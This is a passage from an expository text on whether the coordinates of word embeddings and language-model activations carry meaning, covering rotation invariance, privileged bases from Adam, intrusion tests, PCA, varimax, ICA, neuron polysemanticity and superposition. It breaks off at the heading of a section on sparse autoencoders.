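Plain word2vec training does not favor any particular rotation of the embedding. Each correction adds a multiple of a context vector to a word vector, or the reverse. If we apply the same rotation to all the starting vectors, then train on the same text with the same noise words, every correction is rotated in the same way, and so is the final embedding. The starting values therefore determine how the embedding is oriented relative to the axes. If the starting vectors are scattered evenly in all directions,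 every orientation is equally likely. If a program instead draws each starting number evenly between two limits, the vectors are scattered in a box, whose corners are further from the center than its sides. This makes the axes slightly special, but for a reason unrelated to what the words mean.

The training procedure limits stretching, although the loss doesn't. If we double the second coordinate of the word vectors and halve that of the context vectors, the next correction adds half as much to the second coordinate of "king" as it would have before. It would have to add twice as much to preserve the stretch. This limit may help explain why Carrington and colleagues found that an original GloVe embedding scored better than most randomly rescaled versions of it. Another likely reason is that some of the random multipliers were close to zero, which nearly erased the coordinates they applied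 to.

Many models add a penalty for large numbers. A common one is the sum of the squares of all the coordinates. For "king" this is 9 + 1 = 10 before the turn and 2 + 8 = 10 after it, so this penalty doesn't favor one rotation over another. It can determine the stretching, as Steck and colleagues prove for their linear models when the penalty applies to each set of vectors separately. A penalty on the sum of absolute values does depend on the axes. For "king" that sum is 3 + 1 = 4 before the turn and about 4.24 after it. This penalty favors embeddings in which many coordinates are zero or nearly so, but standard word2vec doesn't include it.

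Researchers can also fix the axes by hand. Yrjänäinen and colleagues prove that setting the context vectors of as many words as there are coordinates removes all the freedom without worsening the fit. The remaining vectors are then identifiable, meaning the data and the stated assumptions determine them. Suppose we give the context word "pie" the vector (1, 0, 0, …). Every word's first coordinate then equals its dot product with "pie", and σ turns that into the predicted probability that the word and "pie" are a real pair. Such a coordinate would be nearly as easy to read as a column in a table of word counts. But its meaning would come from our choice of "pie", and a different list of context words would give equally good coordinates with other meanings. Yrjänäinen and colleagues instead set the chosen vectors to values from an earlier fit, which makes coordinates comparable between fits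 but not readable.

Axes also matter when a model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, as the hidden layers of neural networks do. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to the original vectors, it would change "queen" from (3, −1) to (3, 0) and leave "king" unchanged. After the 45-degree turn, neither word has a negative coordinate, so the function would change neither. A rotation therefore changes what the network computes, and this dependence on the axes gives its neurons a privileged basis. Word2vec applies its only nonlinear function, σ, to dot products rather than to individual coordinates.

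### A privileged basis that nobody designed

The correction rule can have the same effect. Adam, a popular rule for training neural networks, divides each coordinate's correction by a running measure of the size of that coordinate's recent corrections. If the plain correction is (3, 1) at every step, Adam turns it into roughly (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same plain correction becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again produces roughly (1, 1), but in the original axes this is (1.41, 0). Changing only the axes has made the vector move along the first original axis instead of diagonally.

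This seems to happen in large language models, most of which are transformers. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. These coordinates belong to the vector that a transformer keeps for each piece of text as it passes through many layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The layers read from and write to the stream through matrices that training can set freely, so a change of axes in the stream could cancel out just as it does in word2vec. We would therefore not have expected any single coordinate to stand out.

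In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why some coordinates take extreme values, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced extreme values. They calculated the kurtosis of each vector's coordinates, which rises with extreme values and is 3 for a bell curve. If the model stored its information in random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3. It was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the same vectors were randomly rotated. A kurtosis above 3 is therefore a sign of a privileged basis, although a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out.

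Elhage and colleagues then tested two explanations and rejected both. One was layer normalisation, a rescaling step that treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. The extreme values remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions the same. The other was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but rotating the finished model barely affected its performance. They also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their streams was almost exactly 3. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the extreme values to the Adam optimiser. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later supported this explanation by showing that a model with 12 million parameters developed no privileged basis when trained with plain gradient descent instead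 of Adam.

Training can therefore single out certain coordinates as a side effect, without any benefit to the model. A privileged basis is a reason to examine the coordinates one by one, but they may still track nothing that a person would recognise. If word2vec is trained with Adam, its axes may not be like other directions.

### Do the coordinates survive retraining?

If a coordinate stood for something in the language, we would expect to find it again after training on the same text from new starting values. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, tested this with fastText, a relative of word2vec, by training it twice on the Russian Wikipedia with 100 coordinates. He described each coordinate by the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest, then matched coordinates across the two runs as well as he could. The matched lists had little in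 common, but they overlapped much more when he first used principal components to rotate each embedding to a standard position. The two runs had evidently learned much of the same structure in different orientations.

Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe twice, but their results don't show that any particular coordinate appeared both times. They report that, apart from the order of the coordinates, their 110 categories of words had almost the same pattern in both embeddings. They compared how many coordinates stood out for a category and how strongly the embedding as a whole represented it. Two differently rotated embeddings could easily agree on both measures.

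### Asking people to find the intruder

The most direct test is to read the words with the largest values on a coordinate. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) lists these words for the word2vec coordinates where "mathematics" has its largest values. One list reads "ore, greens, badminton, hymns, clay" and another "leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info, booker". The words in each list look unrelated, but the lists ignore plus and minus signs, so a coordinate that ran from sports to minerals could produce such a mixture. Listing the two ends separately would be fairer.

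Readers also easily invent themes for lists of words. The word intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009, guards against this by asking people a question with a right answer. The experimenter takes the top words on one coordinate and adds an intruder, a word that ranks low on that coordinate but high on some other one. If the coordinate has a clear theme, people should be able to spot the intruder. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls the test the de facto standard for judging whether dimensions are interpretable.

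*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) tested whether three judges could find an intruder shuffled in with a coordinate's four top words. In one of the easier sets, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". The 100 sets came from 25 coordinates in each of four embeddings, including one from word2vec's skip-gram. The judges found the intruder 57% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. On 100 sets from sparse versions of the same embeddings, which are longer vectors consisting mostly of zeros, they found it 71% of the time.

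Raw coordinates could still be arbitrary despite the score of 57%, because a random direction might do nearly as well. An embedding puts similar words close together, so words at the far end of any direction will often have something in common. Faruqui and colleagues also used the coordinates on which words varied most, which may be easier to interpret than the rest, and they don't give separate scores for the four embeddings. To show that word2vec's own axes are special, an experiment would have to find that judges do better on them than on the axes of the same embedding after a random rotation.

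### Scoring coordinates against categories

Human judges are expensive, and the intrusion test gives only a right or wrong answer for each set. Şenel and colleagues therefore designed an automatic score based on their 110 categories, which contain 6,559 different words. It works as follows for a category of 91 words, the average size:

1. Take the 455 words with the highest values on a coordinate (five times the size of the category), out of a vocabulary of 50,000.
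2. Work out what percentage of the category's words are among them.
3. Do the same for the 455 words with the lowest values and keep the higher percentage.
4. Repeat this for every category and give the coordinate its best result.

The score for the whole embedding is the average over its coordinates. GloVe's 300 coordinates scored 12.0%, so the best-matching category typically had only about one word in eight near the end of the coordinate. Random numbers scored 5.1%, well above the 0.9% we would expect for a single category at one end, because each coordinate has 220 chances to match a category. A space that Şenel and colleagues built from the categories scored 71.3%, but they built and scored it with the same words.

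The average hides large differences between coordinates. Coordinate 2 mostly picks out the sciences, coordinate 45 combines sciences with housing and rooms, and coordinate 6 responds weakly to many categories. A few clear matches don't establish that those coordinates have a meaning, because with 300 coordinates and 110 categories, some are bound to line up by chance. Another training run could match the sciences to a different coordinate or to none. The comparison with random numbers doesn't establish it either. GloVe has some structure in every direction and random numbers have none, so GloVe could score higher however its axes were rotated. As with the intrusion test, the most informative comparison would be with a randomly rotated copy of the same embedding.

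*Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) reports that rotating skip-gram and GloVe vectors made their coordinates more interpretable while the vectors remained as useful as before. Training had therefore not put the axes where they were easiest to interpret.

Such gains depend on how we measure interpretability. By Zobnin's measure, a coordinate scores highly if similar words have similar values on it, and he proves that no rotation can change the total over all coordinates. If we scale the vectors for "king" and "queen" to length 1, the original coordinates score 3.24 and 0.04. After a 45-degree rotation they score 1.64 each, so the total is still 3.28. The coordinate that scored 0.04 is the one that cleanly separates the two words by gender. Because the score depends on what similar words share, a coordinate that most people would find easy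 to name can score close to zero.

### Deleting half the coordinates

If each coordinate held different information, deleting many of them should seriously harm any task that needed the missing information. Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, using six modern text encoders, which produce one embedding for a whole passage. Across 14 tasks of finding relevant documents and 12 of classifying texts, deleting a random half of the coordinates lowered performance by less than 10% on average, and the result hardly depended on which half they deleted. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that classification and clustering still work well with only the first several coordinates, while finding documents and judging similarity suffer more.

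We would expect this if information were spread over many coordinates, because a dot product is a sum over all of them and a random half of the terms gives a fair estimate of the total. The result is weaker evidence that individual coordinates have no meaning. Even if a text embedding had 1,000 coordinates that each had a clear meaning, a random 500 might be enough to decide which documents are about the same subject.

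Takeshita and colleagues also deleted coordinates one at a time. For the encoder E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 deletions improved the average classification score, but every score stayed between about 0.714 and 0.715, and differences this small are hard to interpret. In five of the six encoders, removing coordinates with unusually large values, like those in the residual stream, made no more difference than removing others. The sixth, E5-Mistral, performed better without 32 such coordinates (0.651) than without 32 ordinary ones (0.626).

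Losing coordinates hurt language models more when they had to write out an answer. Takeshita and colleagues removed half the coordinates from the final vectors that two models use to choose the next word. Qwen 2.5 7B kept almost 99% of its score on a broad multiple-choice exam. But on school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.4% to about 1%, and Qwen did almost as badly. Small errors in each word may add up over a long solution.

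Some newer encoders give their coordinates an order. Matryoshka Representation Learning (Kusupati et al., 2022) trains the first part of each vector to work by itself, at several preset lengths. This breaks the symmetry between early and late coordinates and lets users shorten the vectors to save storage. But if the shortest of these lengths is, for example, 64, and the loss uses only dot products, we can still rotate the first 64 coordinates among themselves without changing the loss, so the method doesn't give any one of them a meaning.

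Word2vec doesn't order its coordinates even in this limited way, and they have little in common with quality dimensions such as brightness.

| | Quality dimension | Word2vec coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | perception, learning, culture or science | random starting values that training adjusts |
| Name | comes with the dimension | none, unless someone adds a label later |
| Scope | one domain, such as colour | the whole vocabulary at once |
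| Number | a few per domain, such as three for colour | whatever the user sets, often 300 |
| Stability under retraining | not applicable, because the theorist chooses the dimension in advance | poor, because a new random start can turn the axes |
| Role in similarity | a separate difference, with a weight that can depend on context | one term in a sum, and a rotation can change the term without changing the sum |

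## Finding dimensions by statistics: principal components, varimax and independent components

The coordinates of a word2vec embedding depend on its random starting values, but the words form the same cloud of points however we turn the axes. We can therefore choose new axes to suit the shape of the cloud. Principal component analysis looks for the directions along which words differ most. Varimax looks for axes on which most words score close to zero, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes on which the scores look least like a bell curve. All three methods work without anyone naming a property in advance, and people then read the results and try to name them.

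### Principal components

Principal component analysis first subtracts the average vector from every word vector, which centres the vectors on the origin. It then finds the direction with the largest variance, meaning the largest average squared position along that direction. Each later component is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier components.

Suppose four words lie at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each stored coordinate has a variance of (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5. The words' positions along the rising diagonal are 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 4. The variance along the falling diagonal is 1, so the rising diagonal is the first component. Rotating the embedding beforehand would change the words' coordinates but not their positions along the components, so the method removes the arbitrary rotation.

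Principal component analysis doesn't determine the sign of a component, because the variance is the same in both directions along a line. It also doesn't determine which direction to use when several have equal variance. If we move the last two words out to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), the variance is 4 in every direction, so any direction could be the first component.

Zobnin compared two training runs and found that the first principal components agreed well, but the later ones had such similar variances that he could not identify them reliably. The first components of the Russian embeddings he studied were fairly easy to describe. They picked out function words, foreign words, first names and surnames and, in a model trained on Wikipedia, the vocabulary of its discussion pages. A high-variance component reflects a division in the corpus, which need not be a property of the things the words refer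 to.

### What word2vec learns, and in what order

For word2vec we can say where the principal components come from. Karkada and colleagues calculated them from word counts, using their simplified version of the model. Let P be how often two words occur together, and Q how often they would do so by chance. With the weighting that they chose, training pushes the dot product of the two words towards

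M = (P − Q) / (½(P + Q))

A pair that occurs together three times as often as chance has a target of 1, a pair at chance has 0, and a pair that never occurs together has −2. Pointwise mutual information, the target for full word2vec, is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, so a least-squares fit to it puts too much weight on them. Embeddings calculated directly from M solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, nearly as many as word2vec, while embeddings calculated from pointwise mutual information solved 8.4%.

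The values of M for all pairs of words form a large symmetric table. The table breaks down into patterns, called eigenvectors, that each give every word a score, and each pattern has a strength λ, called its eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues proved that a model with 200 coordinates learns the 200 strongest patterns, and that these are the principal components of its embeddings.

The model learns the strongest patterns first. The variance along a pattern stays near its small starting value, s², then climbs in an S-shaped curve and levels off at the pattern's strength, λ. This takes about (1/λ) × ln(λ/s²) units of training time. If s² is 0.0001, a pattern of strength 2 takes about 5.0 units and a pattern of strength 1 about 9.2. Stopping training early therefore leaves out the weaker patterns.

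In word2vec embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the words closest to the first component were names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which fits the site's many biographies. The second component was about government and the third about geography. The eleventh still had a clear theme, with "combat", "enemy" and "offensive". By the hundredth, the closest words were "il", "northern", "di", "worker" and "laid", which have no clear theme.

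This is consistent with the finding that word2vec's coordinates are arbitrary. The theory determines each word's score on each pattern, but not which stored coordinates hold those scores. Two training runs can store the same biography and government scores with their axes rotated differently, and principal component analysis recovers the scores from both.

The derivation simplifies word2vec by giving each word one vector instead of two, giving less weight to frequent pairs, and assuming tiny starting values. In real word2vec, the patterns mix slightly as they grow. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a related account of models that predict the next word, in which concepts also emerge as principal components of training-data statistics.

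Even when the components have clear topics, some properties have no axis of their own. Karkada and colleagues looked at differences such as "went" minus "going" and found that each was spread over a few strong components, many of them related to history or change over time. Tense is therefore a slanted direction among the components, as size was in the toy language of wugs and daxes.

### Varimax and the search for simple scores

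Principal components give a good summary of the data in a few dimensions, but any other axes within those dimensions summarise it equally well. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1930s, when they tried to explain people's answers to many test questions by a few underlying factors. Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the axes so that each question depended on as few factors as possible, which he called simple structure. Henry Kaiser turned the idea into an automatic method, varimax, in 1958.

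When principal components all have the same variance, varimax finds the rotation that gives the largest sum of the scores' fourth powers. For example, two words at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores whose fourth powers add up to 2. After a 45-degree rotation, every score is 0.71 or −0.71, and the sum is only 1. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, but the sum of fourth powers is higher when a few scores are large and many are small.

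Park and colleagues illustrate the effect of such rotations with a questionnaire about engineering. Before rotation, a question about defining a problem scored 0.759 and −0.389 on two factors, and one about finding engineering interesting scored 0.630 and 0.521. After rotation, each question scored high on only one factor. The first scored 0.830 and 0.153, and the second scored 0.194 and 0.793. One could then interpret the two factors as problem solving and interest.

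Thurstone recalled that his idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians", who objected that all rotations fit the data equally well, so the data can't favour one. T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin formalised this objection in 1956 for factors that follow a bell curve. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reply that the bell curve is the exception. By Maxwell's theorem, it is the only distribution for which independent variables look the same after every rotation.

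Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the original factors if they are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Varimax can't determine the factors' order or signs, and their scale is set by convention, with each given a variance of 1. Rohe and Zeng also show that estimates from noisy data approach the true factors as the amount of data grows.

Their other theorem shows that any variable that equals zero more than five sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, unless it is always zero. For example, a topic scored 1 in the one article out of ten where it appears and 0 in the rest has a kurtosis of 8.1. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was also checking the condition that makes the rotation recoverable. Rohe and Zeng applied varimax to eight principal components of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. When the components were plotted two at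 a time, the points formed streaks radiating from the centre, and varimax rotated the axes to run along the streaks.

Park and colleagues applied varimax and similar rotations to 300-dimensional embeddings trained on the English Wikipedia. They scored each coordinate with a version of the word intrusion test that needs no human judges. They took the coordinate's top five words and an intruder, then divided the intruder's average distance from the five words by the average distance between the five. A higher ratio means the top words form a tighter group.

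| Version | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| original coordinates | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| parsimax, a related rotation | 1.596 | 1.261 |

These rotations leave every distance between words unchanged, so the gain comes entirely from changing which words rank highest on each coordinate. The top words on one original skip-gram coordinate were "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic". After the parsimax rotation, the top words on one coordinate were "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet", and on another they were "that, which, when, where, but".

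The ratio is computed from the embedding's own distances, so it doesn't measure whether people would see a theme. For skip-gram, the sparse vectors of Faruqui and colleagues scored 1.089, below the original coordinates, although human judges had found intruders more easily in sparse vectors than in ordinary ones. The rotations probably helped, given the large changes in the top words, but the size of the gain depends on the measure.

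### Why ICA can fix a rotation that variance cannot

ICA begins by whitening the data, which means finding the principal components and dividing each by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so variance can't be used to choose between them. ICA instead chooses a rotation of the whitened data by looking at the shape of the distribution along each direction. A sum of independent quantities tends to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do, so the least bell-shaped directions are the best candidates for unmixed sources.

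Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, shows how this works. Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of k. Mixing them at 45 degrees gives u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which also has a variance of 1. Writing E for an average, its kurtosis is

E[u⁴] = (E[s₁⁴] + 6 E[s₁²] E[s₂²] + E[s₂⁴]) / 4 = ((k + 3) + 6 + (k + 3)) / 4 = 3 + k/2

The other terms of the expansion average to zero because the sources are independent and have zero mean. The mixture's excess kurtosis is therefore k/2, half that of either source.

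Suppose each source is zero nine times out of ten and otherwise √10 or −√10 with equal probability, which gives it an excess kurtosis of 7. The table compares directions at different angles from the first source, with a pair of bell-shaped sources for contrast.

| Angle from the first source | Variance | Excess kurtosis, mostly-zero sources | Excess kurtosis, bell-shaped sources |
|---|---|---|---|
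| 0° | 1 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 15° | 1 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 30° | 1 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 45° | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |

The variance doesn't help find the sources, but the kurtosis peaks exactly at the original axis and again at 90 degrees, where the second source lies. If the sources are bell-shaped (Gaussian), the kurtosis is zero at every angle, and no other statistic would help because the cloud of points looks the same from every side. ICA still works if one source is Gaussian, but it cannot separate two Gaussian sources from each other.

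Varimax is closely related to ICA, because summing the fourth powers of whitened scores is the same as summing their kurtosis. FastICA, the usual ICA program, generally replaces the fourth power with a function less sensitive to extreme values, so varimax and FastICA can return different axes.

| Method | What it looks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| principal components | the most variance, at right angles to earlier components | signs, and rotations among directions of equal variance |
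| varimax | a few large scores and many near zero | order, signs and scale, and rotations among bell-shaped factors |
| ICA | the least bell-shaped scores after whitening | order, signs and scale, and rotations among bell-shaped sources |

ICA has a further advantage for word2vec, whose space can be stretched as well as rotated without changing the loss. Stretching changes the variances and so can change the principal components. Whitening undoes any stretch, up to a rotation, and ICA then determines the rotation. In principle, ICA therefore finds the same axes in every version of an embedding that makes the same predictions.

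### The same axes in different languages

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, tried this on 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings. One ICA axis had "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" near the top, and another had "cars" and "ferrari". A few axes often accounted for much of a word's vector. The word "ferrari" scored highly on axes for cars and Italian things, and "kurosawa" on axes for film and Japanese things. On a distance ratio like the one Park and colleagues used, the ICA axes scored 1.57, varimax 1.26 and principal components 1.13. Whitened axes that stayed close to the original coordinates scored 1.04, so their intruders were hardly further from the top words than the top words were from each other.

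Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested fastText embeddings for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each trained on its own text. They ran ICA on each language separately, then used translations to pair the axes whose scores agreed best. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in all seven languages. Some pairs would agree by chance among hundreds of axes, but principal components paired in the same way matched much less well.

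The axes of English fastText also lined up with those of BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, and with those of several image models. One of the image models had learned to match pictures to text, so its agreement with word embeddings is unsurprising, but two others without that training also agreed well.

"Universal" is too strong a word for the axes found by independent component analysis. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used them to translate English words into five other languages, they found the right word 19% of the time, compared with 0.9% using principal components and 85% using a method fitted directly to pairs of translations. The languages evidently share some axes, but much of their structure either differs or is missed by the matching.

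In the same experiment, Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether stretching affects ICA by randomly rotating and rescaling each language's embedding before translating. ICA's accuracy barely changed, from 19.5% to 18.6%, while the accuracy of a method that could only rotate one language's embedding onto another's fell from 85% to 19%.

Axes that are easy to interpret aren't always the best for compressing an embedding. In *SCDTour*, Aida and Bollegala (2025) compared ways of reducing 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. With 100 axes, principal components scored 0.39 on analogies and ICA scored 0.35, compared with 0.50 for the full vectors. An earlier method that placed similar ICA axes side by side and merged neighbours reached 0.46.

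SCDTour extends that method to detect words whose meanings have changed, by also considering how much each axis helps detect change. For example, the meaning of "graft" moved from gardening towards surgery. With 100 merged axes, the word's strongest axis in the earlier period had "pear", "elm" and "shrub" near the top, while its strongest axis in the later period had "pulmonary", "respiratory" and "infection". The strongest principal component for the earlier period instead gave "conceivable, precaution, agatha, believe, alteration". With only five axes, no method gave readable lists, probably because each axis had to combine many unrelated meanings.

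### ICA inside language models

The vectors inside a large language model are harder to analyse, partly because a few of them are extremely long and can dominate the fit. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, scaled every vector to length 1 before running ICA. On a million vectors from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, this raised the number of layers where ICA converged from two to eight. When a few components kept changing, they flagged those and accepted the rest. For the most difficult layers, they looked for fewer components. They also analysed two newer open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B.

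In all three models, random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero and ICA's directions had much more. This confirms that the ICA program worked, but not that its directions mean anything. To test this, Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model and had experts examine the words and contexts where each component was strongest. The experts also wrote prompts that should or should not activate the component. They found a usable description for 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of those descriptions.

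A second expert tested those 127 descriptions with new pairs of prompts and judged 121 of them supported, six partly supported and none wrong. One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", scored −22.7 at "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", but only 1.5 at "through" when "through" replaced "after". Another component responded to advice about video games but not to similar sentences about dinner or office work.

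The audit is good evidence that most ICA components respond to patterns people can describe. It is weaker evidence of how much better they are than other directions, because the experts didn't examine random directions or principal components in the same way. The second expert also saw the original description before testing it, which may have made agreement more likely.

Liu and Han also applied ICA to the models' input embeddings, which don't yet reflect context. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a strong component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also scores highly on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", while the strongest components of "king" include "Letter K" but none for maleness. The usual arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", treats gender as one step that separates the two words. In the ICA components, by contrast, femaleness stands out more in "queen"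 than maleness does in "king", and spelling also distinguishes the words. "Actor" and "actress" differ in a similar way.

### Independence is not the same as meaning

The main objection to these methods is that statistical independence has no necessary connection with meaning. Size and danger are different properties, but large animals tend to be more dangerous. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The first principal component is then size plus danger in equal parts, with a variance of 1.6, and the second is size minus danger, with a variance of 0.4. The second would run from small but dangerous animals, such as wasps, to large but harmless ones, such as manatees. Neither component measures size or danger alone. ICA can't recover both properties either, because whitening makes the scores on its axes uncorrelated.

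ICA may also overlook properties that most things have to some degree. The axes it finds in word embeddings tend to mark topics or kinds of word, such as cars, meals and first names, and most words score near zero on them. Every animal has a size, but if sizes follow roughly a bell curve, ICA's criterion doesn't favor an axis for size. Consistent with this, Liu and Han found that the components with the highest kurtosis tended to need the least preceding text to activate them, often just one word or a short phrase, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. ICA is therefore better suited to finding categories than quality dimensions like brightness or weight.

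Park and colleagues also tried oblique rotations, which drop the requirement that axes be uncorrelated. On their measure of coherence, the oblique version of varimax scored 1.398 for skip-gram, below the 1.477 of the ordinary version but above the 1.258 of the original embedding. Its word similarities agreed better with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.422 compared with 0.374 for the ordinary version. Since each version does better on one measure, it is not obvious which we should prefer.

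A better reply is that independence only has to be useful for finding candidate axes. Evidence that an axis means something comes from other tests, such as whether it reappears in Japanese or how it responds to a new prompt. A property without its own axis can still be a direction that combines several axes, as tense does in word2vec. Even with these replies, we can't infer from ICA alone that people use a dimension, or that a property is missing just because no axis matches it.

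### When the mixing is not linear

ICA assumes that the sources are added together, each multiplied by a fixed amount. Neural networks can transform their inputs nonlinearly, and then independence is no longer enough to recover the sources. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can recover the separate factors behind a dataset without further assumptions about both the data and the model.

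Independence alone cannot identify the original sources if they may have been mixed nonlinearly. Suppose we reshape two independent sources so that both follow the same bell curve, then rotate the pair by 45 degrees. The rotated variables are still independent and still follow bell curves, so we can reshape each one back to the distribution of an original source. The new pair is independent and has exactly the same distributions as the originals, but each new variable depends on both sources. No amount of data could tell us which pair was the original. ICA avoids this problem only because it assumes linear mixing, which rules out the reshaping.

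Locatello and colleagues also found the problem in practice. The methods they tested produced the statistical properties they were designed to encourage, but without labels there seemed to be no way to tell which trained models had separated the factors well.

The ICA results are compatible with their theorem, because linear mixing is the kind of further assumption the theorem requires. Extra data can also help, as differences between people did with the map of colours. But the assumption of linear mixing needs checking for each property, and Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, suggest one way to check it. They ran ICA on embeddings of English sentences and their French translations, then subtracted the scores of each pair. If language is a single direction, most of the difference should fall on one or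 a few components. It did for one model that is good at matching translations, but not for a weaker one.

Across 25 models and several kinds of paired text, the correlation between such concentration and performance varied widely. It was 0.81 for science questions paired with their answers but only 0.18 for documents paired with their summaries. Myntti and colleagues conclude that some relations are closer to linear than others, although they had only 80 summaries. The peaks were clear with 32 or 64 components, but with many more they vanished or the program did not converge.

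## Neurons and sparse dictionaries in language models

ICA can return no more directions than a space has coordinates, and it assumes linear mixing. Both may be problems in a large language model, which could represent more concepts than it has coordinates and transforms its vectors nonlinearly in every layer. But because of these nonlinear steps, the model's neuron activations are coordinates that, unlike word2vec's, we can't rotate without changing what the model computes.

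### What a neuron computes

Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual-stream vector x with its own input weights u, then passes the result through a nonlinear function f. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector v and adds the product to the stream:

activation = f(u · x)

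addition to the stream = activation × v

We can rotate the stream and every neuron's input weights together without changing any activation, but f gives the activations themselves a privileged basis.

The nonlinear function is also a reason training might put a useful combination on a single neuron. Suppose the coordinate x₁ is 1 in text about the Bible, x₂ is 1 in text about authors, both are 0 otherwise, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron that computes f(x₁ + x₂ − 1) then has an activation of 1 when both topics are present and 0 otherwise. A dot product alone can't do this, because its value for the two topics together is always the sum of its values for each separately.

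A model doesn't need a separate neuron for each concept. Later steps add and subtract neurons' outputs, so a model can represent concept A by taking a neuron that responds to "A or B" and subtracting one that responds to B. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components of the activations in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, gave more complete and understandable explanations than individual neurons.

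Many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers. One of them, the gate g, first passes through the function g × σ(g). A gate of 3 becomes 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 if the second number is 2 and −5.7 if it is −2. A gate of −3 becomes −0.14, so the same two numbers give activations of only −0.28 and 0.28. A gated neuron can therefore have large activations of either sign, and researchers often study the positive and negative ones separately.

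### Cats, cars and superposition

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and language models seemed to be full of them. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons, although the most natural unit of computation, were not a natural unit for human understanding. In the study's small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

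The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. For example, a plane can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart. We can read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that concept's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

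| Active concepts | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two numbers can store any one of the three concepts perfectly if only that one is active. When two are active, both readings are too low, and when all three are active, the concepts cancel out. The first coordinate is non-zero for every concept, so it would appear polysemantic if examined alone.

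Five directions, 72 degrees apart, cause worse confusion. If the first and third concepts are active, each reads 0.19, while the inactive second concept reads 0.62. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the same problem with a pair of neurons in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple". Concepts interfere much less in spaces with many coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 (one divided by the square root of 4,096), so a few active concepts barely change one another's readings.

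*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons researchers observe. If a model stored just two concepts in two neurons, along the diagonals of the plane the neurons define, both neurons would respond to both concepts, but a rotation could separate them. With three concepts in a plane, no rotation can give each concept its own axis, because a plane has only two perpendicular axes.

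### How a sparse autoencoder works

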